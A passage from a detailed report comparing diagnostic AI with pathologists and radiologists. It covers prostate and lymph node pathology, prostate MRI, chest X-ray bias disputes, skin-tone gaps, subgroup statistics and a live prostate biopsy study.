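| Larger metastases (2 mm or more) | Sensitivity | 99.3% | 100% |
| Micrometastases (0.2 to 2 mm) | Sensitivity | 81.9% | 95.8% |
| Isolated tumor cells (under 0.2 mm) | Sensitivity | 68.0% | 96.2% |
| No cancer | Specificity | 93.9% | 84.2% |

The median time per slide fell by 31.5%. The pathologists gained most on isolated tumor cells, even though the AI was weakest there, with an AUC of 0.923 compared with 0.994 for micrometastases. An AI can help with a task it does relatively poorly if clinicians do it even worse.

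The loss of specificity came almost entirely from three of the 19 cancer-free slides, on each of which AI false alarms misled at least five of the six pathologists. One slide contained a floater, a stray piece of tissue from elsewhere. Another had clumps of histiocytes, immune cells that can resemble this type of cancer. Huang and colleagues expect fewer such errors in practice, where a pathologist can order IHC or compare the node with the original tumor. They also think the unusually high share of slides with tiny metastases encouraged the pathologists to trust the AI's alarms. Both claims are plausible, but only a study of routine cases could confirm them.

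### Prostate MRI and chest X-rays

Men often have an MRI scan before a prostate biopsy, and a radiologist scores it from 1 to 5 on the PI-RADS scale. A score of 3 or more usually counts as positive. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test of AI on this task. The study recruited 61 readers from 17 countries and gave each one 60 scans from a set of 360. Readers assessed each of their scans twice, with and without the AI's output, at least four weeks apart. Half the scans were read with the AI first and half without it first, so practice cannot explain the difference between assisted and unassisted results, as it might in Bulten and colleagues' study.

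The AI combined the five best algorithms from an international competition. It gave each man a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the scan. The target was cancer of Grade Group 2 or higher, which 122 of the 360 men had.

| | Readers alone | Readers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.947 |
| Sensitivity at PI-RADS 3 or more | 94.3% | 96.8% | |
| Specificity at PI-RADS 3 or more | 46.7% | 50.1% | |

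The readers improved with the AI's help but were still less accurate than the AI alone. Assisted readers and the AI were compared only by AUC, so the difference may not hold at the threshold a hospital uses.

The readers changed their score in a third of the 3,660 readings. The result went from negative to positive in 278 readings and from positive to negative in 330. Among scans that readers scored as negative, the share with significant cancer fell from 6% to 3%, which would make it safer to spare those men a biopsy. But readers with the AI still scored about half of the men without significant cancer as positive. Twilt and colleagues suggest that readers were more reluctant to miss a cancer than to order an unnecessary biopsy.

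Less experienced readers gained more from the AI, with their AUC rising by 0.053, compared with 0.018 for experts. The researchers defined experts as those who had read more than 1,000 scans in total and more than 200 a year. With the AI, the less experienced group had a higher AUC but lower specificity than the experts had without it. The researchers sorted readers by experience and not by their scores in the study, so luck in the first round cannot explain this difference, though it might in Bulten and colleagues' results.

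Some features of the test probably favored the AI. The scans came from a collection on which the AI had already performed well, and only 74 of the 360 were from a hospital that was new to it. The researchers excluded scans with severe artifacts. Readers did not see the contrast images that the radiologists in the clinic had used, though they did know each man's age, prostate volume and PSA level (a blood marker for prostate cancer).

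The reference standard may have made the AI look less accurate than it was. The original radiologists' reports guided which men had a biopsy, and 61 men did not have one. The researchers counted those men as free of significant cancer if none had appeared after at least three years. A slow-growing tumor that the first radiologist missed could remain undetected that long, and if the AI found it, the study would count the finding as a false alarm.

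In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu and colleagues (2024) analyzed 140 radiologists working on 15 chest X-ray diagnostic tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit from AI assistance, so a hospital could not reliably use staff records to decide who needs the software. Radiologists who performed poorly unaided did not consistently gain more either. The AI's accuracy mattered more, because its wrong predictions made the radiologists less accurate.

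The two studies used different software and different kinds of image, so they don't contradict each other. A plausible explanation is that reading prostate MRI well takes long specialist practice, which leaves newcomers further behind, whereas most radiologists read chest X-rays throughout their careers. Neither study tested that explanation.

### Working out a diagnosis

A pathologist or radiologist usually receives one specimen or scan and a narrow question about it, but a physician seeing a new patient must decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Microsoft's MAI-DxO makes these decisions in sequence. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it simulates a panel of clinical experts who choose the next question or test and revise their working diagnosis after each answer.

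Microsoft's researchers published their comparison of AI with physicians in *Science* in October 2026. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The physician or the AI began with a short summary and had to request any further information from a second AI model that held the full case. The researchers also ran a test on records of patients admitted through US emergency departments, which are closer to everyday work. The first three rows below show the results of both tests, which 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

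| Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct | AI's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | 61 points |
| Journal cases, physicians with textbooks and web search | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| Emergency admissions | 80% | 47% | 33 points |
| Emergency records, a different AI | 67% | 55% | 12 points |

The last row comes from another study in *Science*, in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the written records of real emergency patients. The percentages are from Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) and include diagnoses that were close to correct. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one patient whose heart inflammation the model correctly traced to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease.

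In Microsoft's study, the AI was almost as accurate on the emergency cases as on the journal cases, so its lead shrank mainly because the physicians did better. Software that can draw on a large body of published medicine has an advantage on rare diseases, which a generalist may never have seen. The AI's lead on the hardest cases is therefore a poor estimate of its lead in an ordinary clinic. The lead in Boston was smaller still, but the AI, the physicians and possibly the rule for a correct answer all differed, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 33 points to 12 came from using real records.

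The result also depends on which physicians the AI is compared with. 박 reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that Microsoft compared its AI with internists and general practitioners, although hospitals send such difficult cases to specialists or teams. In the study, the AI outperformed generalists working alone, so a rheumatologist deciding whether to accept its diagnosis of a rheumatic disease would need a comparison with rheumatologists.

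Simulated cases also leave out much of what a physician does to reach a diagnosis. The physician cannot examine the patient, notice that someone looks ill, or rephrase a question after a confused reply. Someone has already recorded the findings, and in a published case that person usually knew the diagnosis and could select what was relevant. Journals choose cases for their unusual, definite diagnoses. Physicians ordinarily see many people with minor illnesses that pass without a diagnosis, and a test that leaves these people out cannot show how often the AI would suspect a serious disease in patients who don't have one.

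The cost estimates have the same limitation. 박 reports that MAI-DxO cut the estimated cost of testing to a half or a third of what existing systems required. That figure comes from difficult or urgent cases, so it is weak evidence of how many tests the AI would order for a patient with a mild cough. Microsoft has begun studies with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess that could address some of these gaps.

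### Which findings carry over

Clinicians' overall scores rose with AI help in the studies of prostate grading and prostate MRI, and their sensitivity rose in the lymph node study. It is less clear whether a clinician with an AI does better than the AI alone. In the grading study, the median score of pathologists using the AI was slightly above the AI's own, but MRI readers using an AI still scored below that AI alone. This may be because pathologists can easily recognize some of the AI's mistakes. Bulten and colleagues note that a person can often spot errors caused by ink, poor scanning or damaged tissue. Twilt and colleagues had removed the worst MRI scans, which may have left readers fewer obvious errors to correct.

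Saraf and colleagues tested a prostate system, and Huang and colleagues tested a lymph node system. Flawed or unusual tissue caused false alarms in both. Because different companies built the systems for different organs, pathologists have some reason to check for folds, staining flaws and stray tissue whichever product they use. Recognizing these problems matters because Huang and colleagues found that a convincing false alarm can mislead almost everyone who sees it.

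The tendency to assign too high a grade may be specific to one product, so a pathologist using a different system shouldn't expect it to err in the same direction. Saraf and colleagues propose that their software ignore high-grade areas below a minimum size. That change could reduce the problem or even make the grades too low.

Other findings may also depend on the reference standard. With IHC on every slide, the AI might have lost its small lead in detecting prostate cancer, and the lymph node AI might have been right about some nodes where it disagreed with all four pathologists. A hospital that uses IHC or follow-up to determine the correct diagnosis could therefore reach a different conclusion from the published one about whether the AI or the clinicians are more accurate, even with the same software and equally skilled clinicians.

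## What studies show for different groups of patients

Many diagnostic AIs are less accurate for some groups of patients than for others. Clinicians may be less accurate for the same groups, so they can't tell from the AI's gap alone whose answer to favor. Suppose an AI detects 96% of cancers in biopsies from younger men and 90% in biopsies from older men, while a pathologist detects 94% and 85%, and both raise the same number of false alarms. The AI does worse on older men than on younger men, but a hospital that relied on the pathologist for older men because of this gap would miss more cancers.

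Studies of these gaps often test only the AI. They can show where a problem might be, but not who reads those cases better.

### Pathology slides

In 2024, a team led by researchers at Mass General Brigham reported in *Nature Medicine* that standard pathology AI systems performed differently across patient demographic groups. Foundation models, which developers train on very large image collections and then adapt to a particular task, partly reduced these differences, according to Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*.

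Later work looked for the causes. Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* describes a December 2025 study that tested four models on slides from 20 cancer types. Accuracy differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models were worse at telling apart types of lung cancer when the patient was African American or male, and types of breast cancer when the patient was younger. Some groups had contributed few training slides, but accuracy also differed between groups that had contributed similar numbers. The researchers suspect that the models learned to recognize a cancer best in the groups where it is common. The models may also have used signs of particular mutations to identify cancer type, which works less well in groups where those mutations are rarer.

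The same team then changed the training to reward models for separating cancer types and ignoring differences between demographic groups, which reduced the disparities by about 88%. A gap can shrink because the worse group improves or because the better group gets worse, so a hospital would still need to know the models' accuracy in each group. It would also need the pathologists' accuracy, which Caruso does not give. The study's senior author calls reading demographics from a slide a "mission impossible" for a human pathologist. Pathologists are therefore unlikely to use race as a clue, but they could still make more mistakes in a group whose tumors look unusual.

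In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict sex, age group and self-reported race from 1.3 million slides at Mount Sinai in New York. Averaged across organs, the AUC was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race. Race was easiest to predict from skin (0.79) and close to chance from pancreas (0.53). The researchers stress that the presence of this information in slides does not mean a diagnostic model uses it.

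In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers use the signature that a hospital's staining and scanning leave on its slides as a clue to the diagnosis. They trained classifiers on slides from two hospitals at a time and varied how closely the diagnosis was tied to the hospital, from no relationship to the closest match possible. In the test slides, hospital and diagnosis were always unrelated, so relying on the signature would lead to errors.

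The classifiers' accuracy fell as the link between center and diagnosis in the training data grew stronger, which means that they had learned to use the center as a clue to the diagnosis. The size of the drop depended on the foundation model. ComBat, a standard statistical correction for differences between centers, lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 combinations of model, method and dataset. A similar link could arise in practice if a cancer center supplied most of the malignant training slides and a general hospital most of the benign ones. The experiment did not test pathologists, but they have little reason to diagnose cancer from the color of a laboratory's stain.

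### The dispute over chest X-rays

The best-known study of demographic gaps in medical imaging is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained models on three large public datasets to predict "no finding", the label for an X-ray that shows no disease, and counted how often the models gave it to patients who did have a recorded finding. In the dataset with the most demographic detail, this happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and those with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The same groups tended to have fewer false alarms, so the models were biased towards labelling them healthy, rather than just making more errors of every kind.

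*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) argued in reply that the study could not show whether the models were biased. One reason it gave was that the groups differed in case mix. In one of the datasets, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. A model can learn that younger patients are more often healthy and give them higher "no finding" scores. If the same threshold applies to every group, more young patients will score above it, including some who are ill.

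The other part concerns the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Suppose 100 patients in one group have a disease, but the reports fail to mention it for 20 of them. An AI that learned to miss the same 20 would get a perfect score on test data with the same flaw, while an AI that recognized all 100 would appear to make 20 mistakes. The test could therefore hide a model's bias or make an accurate model look biased. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had acknowledged that their labels might carry clinicians' biases.

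Later evidence on the labels is mixed. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) found substantial errors in the "no finding" labels of one of these datasets and concluded that they might partly explain the gaps between age groups. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists seldom disagreed, and at generally similar rates across demographic groups, and inferred that labeling errors were probably not a major cause of gaps between groups. Disagreement rates differed more by age, but the paper attributes this to older patients having more disease. Low disagreement is evidence only against random errors, because radiologists who all make the same mistake about a group would also agree.

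There is stronger evidence that much of the racial gap arises from applying one threshold to all patients. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on patients from two US hospitals. They compared how well each model ranked patients (its AUC) with its error rates at a single threshold. Within each hospital, no model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC, but false-positive rates differed significantly by race for 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other.

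The group with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed disease. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical model raised false alarms on 13 of 100 X-rays without the finding from Hispanic patients and 28 of 100 from White patients. When the finding was present, the model detected it in 50 of 100 X-rays from Hispanic patients and 70 of 100 from White patients. Lowering the threshold for Hispanic patients, which doesn't require retraining, would catch more disease but raise more false alarms. The mammography AI that flagged far more cases from one maker's machines than from another's may have a similar problem.

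Lotfinia and colleagues did not test separate thresholds for different patient groups, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues give two reasons to hesitate. Race is partly a social category with unclear boundaries, and groups defined by race, sex and age together soon become too small to set a reliable threshold. A less contentious option is to adjust for a technical feature. Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier work by Lotter in which setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views narrowed a racial gap in missed disease.

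The study also shows that pooling patients from different hospitals can mislead. When the researchers pooled all their patients, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUC, though none did within either hospital. All the Hispanic patients came from one hospital and most of the Asian patients from the other, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. Similarly, most of the gaps between insurance groups were no longer significant when the researchers compared patients of similar age.

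The models may still rank patients of some races less accurately than others, even though the difference was not significant. At the first hospital, the median difference in AUC was 0.060, and a typical test would have needed a difference of about 0.082 to reach significance. Ranking accuracy differed by age in 64 of the 117 models, so changing the threshold alone would not be enough.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the comparison with radiologists that the findings above lack, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They tested the AI on 666 chest X-rays that three radiologists had also read. Overall, the AI was about as accurate as the radiologists or better on the three conditions the study highlights. But its rate of missed disease differed more between men and women, young and old, and Black and White patients than the radiologists'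 rate did.

Clinicians need this kind of evidence, but the study has two weaknesses. It mainly compares the sizes of the gaps, and a reader with a larger gap can still miss less disease in the worse-off group, as in the prostate example. Its p-values are also implausibly small for 666 X-rays (one is around 10⁻²⁰⁶), possibly because the test treated computer-generated resamples of the data as new patients. The radiologists' smaller gaps are a reason to check the AI's negative results in the affected groups, but not yet to assume that radiologists are more accurate there.

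### Skin tone

Dermatology has better evidence on clinicians, because researchers have measured their accuracy by skin tone with and without AI. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians to diagnose 46 skin diseases from images. Dermatologists were right 38% of the time and primary care physicians 19%, and both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. If an AI had the same four-point gap, that would give physicians no reason to favor their own answers on dark skin.

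The researchers also gave the physicians help from an AI intended to work equally well across skin tones. It raised the accuracy of both professions by more than a third, but it also widened the gap in primary care physicians' accuracy between skin tones. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) later tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people and found, by contrast, that an AI balanced across skin tones improved accuracy and reduced the disparities. The two experiments used different software and different kinds of explanation, so it is hard to say why the gap widened in one and narrowed in the other.

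How much a gap in the AI's accuracy matters also depends on who uses the AI. *Nature Medicine* published the second experiment in August 2026, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* gives some of the results. The AI's written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the explanations help lay people on average only if the AI is right more than 21 / (13 + 21) = 62% of the time. An AI that was right on 75% of light-skin images and 55% of dark-skin images would then help the first group of patients and harm the second, assuming that people respond to it the same way for both groups.

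Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, although they deferred to it more if they saw its answer before forming their own. Medical students followed wrong advice more often than experienced physicians did. When the AI performs worse for a group of patients, an experienced clinician may therefore catch some of the extra errors that a trainee would accept. These results do not show whether clinicians notice that a model is biased.

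Small samples limit conclusions about patients with dark skin. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference by skin type in the dermatology images they tested. However, only 689 of the 5,000 images came from people with the two darkest skin types, and a difference in AUC typically had to exceed 0.07 to be significant.

### Why an AI does worse in one group

A shortage of training cases is the most familiar explanation. A pathologist who has worked for years with the under-represented group may well read that group's cases better than the AI, while one who trained on much the same population as the AI may have the same weakness. Adding cases does not always help, though. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* notes that racial gaps in X-ray models are not simply due to under-representation. When Lotfinia and colleagues balanced the races in their pretraining images,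 the difference in false positives stayed about the same.

Wrong labels for one group of patients in the training data do more harm to that group when a model can easily tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabeled a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group of each dataset as healthy, then tested the trained models on correct labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly when the groups were hard to tell apart in the images (an AUC below 0.9), because the model could learn the correct pattern from the other group. When the groups were easier to distinguish, accuracy fell more for the mislabeled group. By this threshold, race is usually too hard to identify from a pathology slide for the harm from such errors to be confined to one racial group. Sex is sometimes easy enough to identify, as Chen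 and colleagues predicted it from stomach tissue with an AUC of 0.97.

In a simulation with mammograms, *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) found that a patient group's results depended on whether the researchers had set the threshold on correctly labeled images. If labels are wrong because clinicians made mistakes, a comparison that uses those labels will favor the clinicians. A hospital that suspects this should wait for an independent reference standard, such as immunohistochemistry (IHC) or follow-up, before trusting either the AI or the clinician more.

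An AI can perform differently across patient groups even when every label is right, because the groups' disease differs. One group may have smaller tumors, earlier disease or a different prevalence. *From Detection to Mitigation* reports an enlarged heart in 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients in its data. If one group's cases are harder, the clinician will probably do worse on them too, so the AI's lower performance there is little help in deciding whether to trust the AI or the clinician. Comparing the two on tumors of similar size or disease at a similar stage is more useful, as is checking whether the AI's threshold suits the group.

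Clinicians have the clearest advantage when a gap in the AI's performance comes from a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the disease in the training images but is not part of it. For example, chest drains made a collapsed lung easier for an AI to detect. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions another example, text markers embedded in X-rays. In dermatology, *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) identified blue or purple marks on the skin as a likely shortcut in one model and checked this by adding such marks to generated pictures of plain skin. A dermatologist would ignore these marks because they are recognizable as ink.

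Shortcuts can also make an AI look better than it is. If every malignant lesion in a test set has ink around it, the AI may score very well by detecting the ink, then fail at a clinic that photographs lesions before marking them. A researcher quoted in MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* advises hospitals to evaluate outside models on their own data, because fairness on the developer's data may not hold for other patients.

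### How to read a subgroup table

If an AI's benefit is statistically significant in one group of patients and not in another, that doesn't show that it helps the first group more, though readers of published subgroup results often conclude that it does. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Six radiologists read 258 examinations, half of them with cancer, first unaided and then at least two weeks later with a commercial AI. Their AUC rose from 0.921 to 0.953. The table shows the results for several groups.

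| Group | AUC without AI | AUC with AI | Gain (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 0.906 | 0.946 | 0.041 (0.017 to 0.065) | 0.002 |
| 50 and over | 0.911 | 0.953 | 0.043 (0.014 to 0.073) | 0.004 |
| Dense breasts | 0.902 | 0.944 | 0.042 (0.021 to 0.064) | <0.001 |
| Tumors up to 2 cm | 0.889 | 0.933 | 0.044 (0.019 to 0.070) | <0.001 |
| Tumors of 2 to 5 cm | 0.891 | 0.952 | 0.060 (−0.002 to 0.129) | 0.062 |

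The biggest gain in the paper's table was for larger tumors, but it was not statistically significant because there were fewer of these tumors, which made the confidence interval wide. The paper describes the gains in easier groups, including this one, as minimal and emphasizes the significant gains for small tumors and dense breasts.

The right question is whether the two gains differ from each other, and an interaction test answers it. Di Grezia, Nazzaro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cancer Detection*, give the formula:

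z = (gain in group 1 − gain in group 2) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The standard error (SE) measures each gain's uncertainty and is roughly the width of the 95% interval divided by 3.92. It is 0.131 / 3.92 = 0.033 for larger tumors and 0.051 / 3.92 = 0.013 for small ones. The gains differ by 0.016, and the square root of the sum of the squared SEs is 0.036, so z, the first number divided by the second, is about 0.45. The difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if z were above 1.96 or below −1.96, so there is no sign that the AI helped more with one size than the other.

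The results don't prove that it helped both groups equally, either. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.05 to 0.09, so either group could have gained substantially more than the other. The calculation is approximate because it treats the two gains as independent, even though the same radiologists read images from both groups.

The study cannot show that the AI is more useful in dense breasts than in non-dense ones. Only 27 women were known to have non-dense breasts, and only three of them had benign lesions. An AUC compares cancers with benign lesions, so any AUC for this group would depend on those three women.

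The same test works for comparing the AI directly with the clinician, where each "gain" is the AI's lead over the clinician in one group. A significant result means that the lead differs between the groups, but the AI may still be ahead in both. To justify relying on the clinician in one group, a hospital also needs evidence that the clinician is ahead there. Kwon and colleagues report the radiologists' unaided results by group but not the AI's, so their table cannot show which was better in any group.

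One pair of results in the study does pass the interaction test. Specificity rose by 15.1 points among general radiologists and fell by 7.4 among breast specialists, a difference with a z of about 3.5. However, the specialists' figures match the average of readers 1 and 4, and the paper describes reader 4 as a general radiologist and reader 3 as a specialist. Grouping the readers by those descriptions gives a rise of 12.4 points for general radiologists and a fall of 1.9 for specialists. Specificity also fell by 11.6 points for one of these two specialists and rose by 7.8 for the other, so their average is weak evidence of how the AI would affect a third.

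## Comparing AI and pathologist on live biopsies

Published comparisons involve other hospitals' patients, scanners and pathologists, so a department that wants to know how an AI compares with its own staff has to test both on its own biopsies. Articulate Pro, Browning and colleagues' study of Paige Prostate, has a good design to copy and, in places, improve on. In 2021 NICE, which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on new technology, judged the evidence for this software low to moderate and called for UK studies, according to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*. Three hospitals took part in Articulate Pro, listed in the results as sites A, B and C.

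### Four phases

The study ran for about two years from June 2022 and introduced the AI in stages. In a second read, the pathologist records an answer before seeing the AI's output. In a concurrent read, the output is available from the start.

| Phase | When pathologists could see the AI's output | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | Never | 564 |
| 2. Second-read pilot | After recording a diagnosis | 59 |
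| 3. Full second read | After recording a diagnosis | 386 |
| 4. Concurrent read | At any time | 604 |

All 11 pathologists were specialists in urological pathology. Before using the AI on patients, they practiced on about 20 cases chosen to include difficult diagnoses and both good and bad AI outputs. This pilot let them get used to the software and data entry, and the researchers left its results out of the analysis.

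The second read is the only phase in which the AI and the pathologist give independent answers on the same biopsy, so it is the one that can show where each does better. Comparing the baseline with the concurrent read shows how the department's use of stains and its reporting times changed, but the two phases involved different patients.

### Lock, reveal, adjudicate

Each case in the second read went through four steps:

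1. The pathologist diagnosed the case without the AI, after ordering any immunohistochemistry (IHC), deeper tissue sections or second opinions, and locked that report in a study database.
2. The pathologist opened the AI's output.
3. If the two answers differed in a way the protocol had defined, the pathologist ordered IHC or asked a colleague for an opinion.
4. The pathologist signed the final report, and the database kept both versions.

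The definitions in step 3 matter because discordant cases, where the AI and the pathologist give different answers, are common and many are harmless. A difference in detection counted only if it could move the whole case from benign to cancer or atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), or the reverse, so if the pathologist had already found cancer in one core, an extra flag on another did not need investigation. For grading, the pathologists compared the highest Grade Group in the case. They ignored any grade the AI gave to tissue the pathologist did not consider malignant, and differences between Grade Groups 4 and 5, which seldom affect the immediate choice of treatment.

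These rules save work but lose some information. For instance, they hide false flags in men who have cancer elsewhere in the prostate, so a department that wants to know how well the AI locates tumors would need to count by core.

Even with these exemptions, the pathologists adjudicated 158 of the 386 cases (41%), 16 of them by choice. That led to 21 changed reports, about one for every seven or eight adjudications. A board at each hospital, with a pathologist and a urologist or oncologist, then judged whether each change could have affected the man's treatment.

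### Which reports changed

Of the 21 changes (5.4% of cases), 19 were to the grade, which went up in 12 cases and down in seven. The other two changed benign reports, one to Grade Group 1 cancer and one to ASAP. The boards thought that five changes (1.3% of cases) could have affected treatment, including both changes to benign reports. One of those two men began active surveillance, and the other's doctors would be quicker to repeat the biopsy if his blood test worsened. The other three were grade changes, of which one made surveillance an option, one ruled it out and one made treatment more likely than watchful waiting. With only five such cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 3%.

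A changed grade does not mean the AI was right. Nine of the 19 final grades matched the AI's, and the other ten matched neither the AI's grade nor the pathologist's first one. In two of those ten, the pathologist had assigned Grade Group 3, the AI had assigned 4, and the final grade was 2. In another, the pathologist and the AI had both assigned 4, and the final grade was 3. In these ten cases the AI helped, if at all, by prompting a second look. Second opinions on randomly chosen biopsies would also change some grades, and without knowing how many, a department cannot tell how much of the 5.4% to credit to the AI.

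### Detection

The next table gives the AI's results for whole cases, with 95% intervals. Browning and colleagues counted cancer and ASAP as positive, and benign tissue and prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia (PIN) as negative. PIN is a growth of abnormal cells inside the glands that is not cancer. The negative predictive value is the share of the AI's negative results that were correct.

| Phase and site | Sensitivity | Specificity | Negative predictive value |
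|---|---|---|---|
| Second read, A | 96.7% (93.3–98.7) | 59.0% (42.1–74.4) | 76.7% (57.7–90.1) |
| Second read, B | 96.4% (91.0–99.0) | 76.9% (56.4–91.0) | 83.3% (62.6–95.3) |
| Concurrent read, A | 99.3% (97.3–99.9) | 89.6% (79.7–95.7) | 96.8% (88.8–99.6) |
| Concurrent read, B | 100% (97.0–100) | 82.4% (65.5–93.2) | 100% (87.7–100) |
| Concurrent read, C | 95.3% (88.4–98.7) | 100% (86.8–100) | 86.7% (69.3–96.2) |

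Nine of the AI's 11 misses in the second read were ASAP, for which the software has no category and pathologists have no clear criteria. Judged against the final reports, the AI missed two of 293 cancers but nine of 28 ASAP cases. A single sensitivity figure hides that difference, so a department should report sensitivity for cancer and ASAP separately.

The low specificity comes partly from counting by case. The biopsies averaged between eight and nine slides, and a false flag on any slide made a benign case a false positive. If an AI wrongly flagged 3% of benign slides and its errors were independent, it would flag about 24% of benign nine-slide cases. These results are therefore not comparable with the slide-level figures from retrospective studies.

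At the end of the study, eight of the 11 pathologists answered a survey. They ranked as the AI's most useful output its support for a benign diagnosis when it had flagged nothing. All eight were confident that in most such cases they would find nothing worse than PIN. Browning and colleagues contrast this confidence with the negative predictive values of 77% and 83% in the second read.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. Of the 54 cases in which the AI flagged nothing, 43 were benign, nine were ASAP and two were cancer, so 96% were free of diagnosed cancer. The share that were benign, 80%, was also low because 83% of the men had cancer or ASAP. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would have been about 95% if half the men had had neither. The pathologists' confidence in a negative result was reasonable for cancer, but such a result was poor evidence against ASAP.

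### Grading

The AI and the unaided pathologist gave the same Grade Group in 117 of 183 malignant cases at site A (64%) and 50 of 98 at site B (51%). Cohen's kappa was 0.51 at site A and 0.38 at site B. The grades were more than one group apart in 7% of cases at site A and 13% at site B.

Browning and colleagues consider this not very different from the agreement between two pathologists. However, when the study's pathologists graded a common set of cases beforehand, their multi-reader kappa was 0.63. The two exercises used different cases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that these specialists agreed with one another more than with the AI. In the survey, six of the eight said that the AI's grade matched their own in most cases, though at site B this was barely true during the second read.

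None of these figures shows whether the AI or the pathologist graded better. IHC does not determine the grade, so a department has to rely on other pathologists' opinions, and how it obtains them matters more for grading than for detection.

### Fewer extra stains

The share of cases in which pathologists requested IHC fell at all three hospitals between the baseline and the concurrent read.

| Site | Baseline | Concurrent read | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
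|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.9% | 24.1% | 0.50 (0.35–0.71) |
| B | 25.7% | 14.0% | 0.43 (0.23–0.82) |
| C | 40.0% | 20.7% | 0.33 (0.17–0.62) |

The odds ratios adjust for differences in diagnosis between the phases, since ASAP cases need IHC far more often. Only one of the eight pathologists surveyed thought the AI might reduce IHC requests, and six were neutral, so most had not noticed the change in their own behavior. Reporting also became 30 hours faster at site A but did not change statistically significantly at the other two sites.

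Browning and colleagues attribute the drop in IHC use to pathologists feeling more certain with the AI's help. Fewer stains are a benefit only if that certainty is justified, and nobody checked by staining the cases diagnosed without IHC. The researchers were reassured that the mix of diagnoses did not differ significantly between the two phases at any hospital. But the share of benign cases at site C fell from 34% to 23%, and the sample was too small to show whether that was chance. A department could separate the AI's effect from other changes over time by switching it on and off in randomly chosen weeks. It could also test whether the pathologists' certainty is justified by staining a random sample of the cases diagnosed without IHC.

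### When the AI helps to write the answer key

The reference standard for the detection results was the final report, which the pathologist signed after seeing the AI's output. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that including a test in its own reference standard causes incorporation bias, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. If a pathologist accepts a false flag, the cancer is recorded in the report and the flag counts as a true positive. If a pathologist dismisses a real cancer because the AI didn't flag it, the result counts as a true negative.

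This could help explain why the AI seemed to improve. At sites A and B together, its specificity was 66% in the second read and 87% in the concurrent read, although the software had not changed. A gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 800 comparisons, though Browning and colleagues think the small number of benign cases is the most likely reason for it. Pathologists may have relied more on the AI when they could see its output from the start. The mix of cases may also have changed. At site A, the AI flagged 88% of cases in the second read and 82% in the concurrent read, and the pathologists could not influence what it flagged.

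The final report also reflects the pathologist's first answer, probably more than the AI's. Measured against that report, the unaided pathologists in the second read found 319 of 321 positive cases and raised no false alarms among 65 benign ones, while the AI found 310 and raised 22 false alarms. The pathologists were almost certain to score better, because whoever gave the first answer also decided whether to change it.

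Browning and colleagues did not convene an expert panel because it would have delayed reports. A panel could instead read a sample of cases after the reports have gone out, without seeing the AI's or the pathologist's answers, and use IHC where detection is in doubt. If the panel found a serious error, the hospital would have to correct the report. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, distinguishes a standard's independence from its accuracy. This panel would be independent of both the AI and the pathologist, but it could still get a grade wrong.

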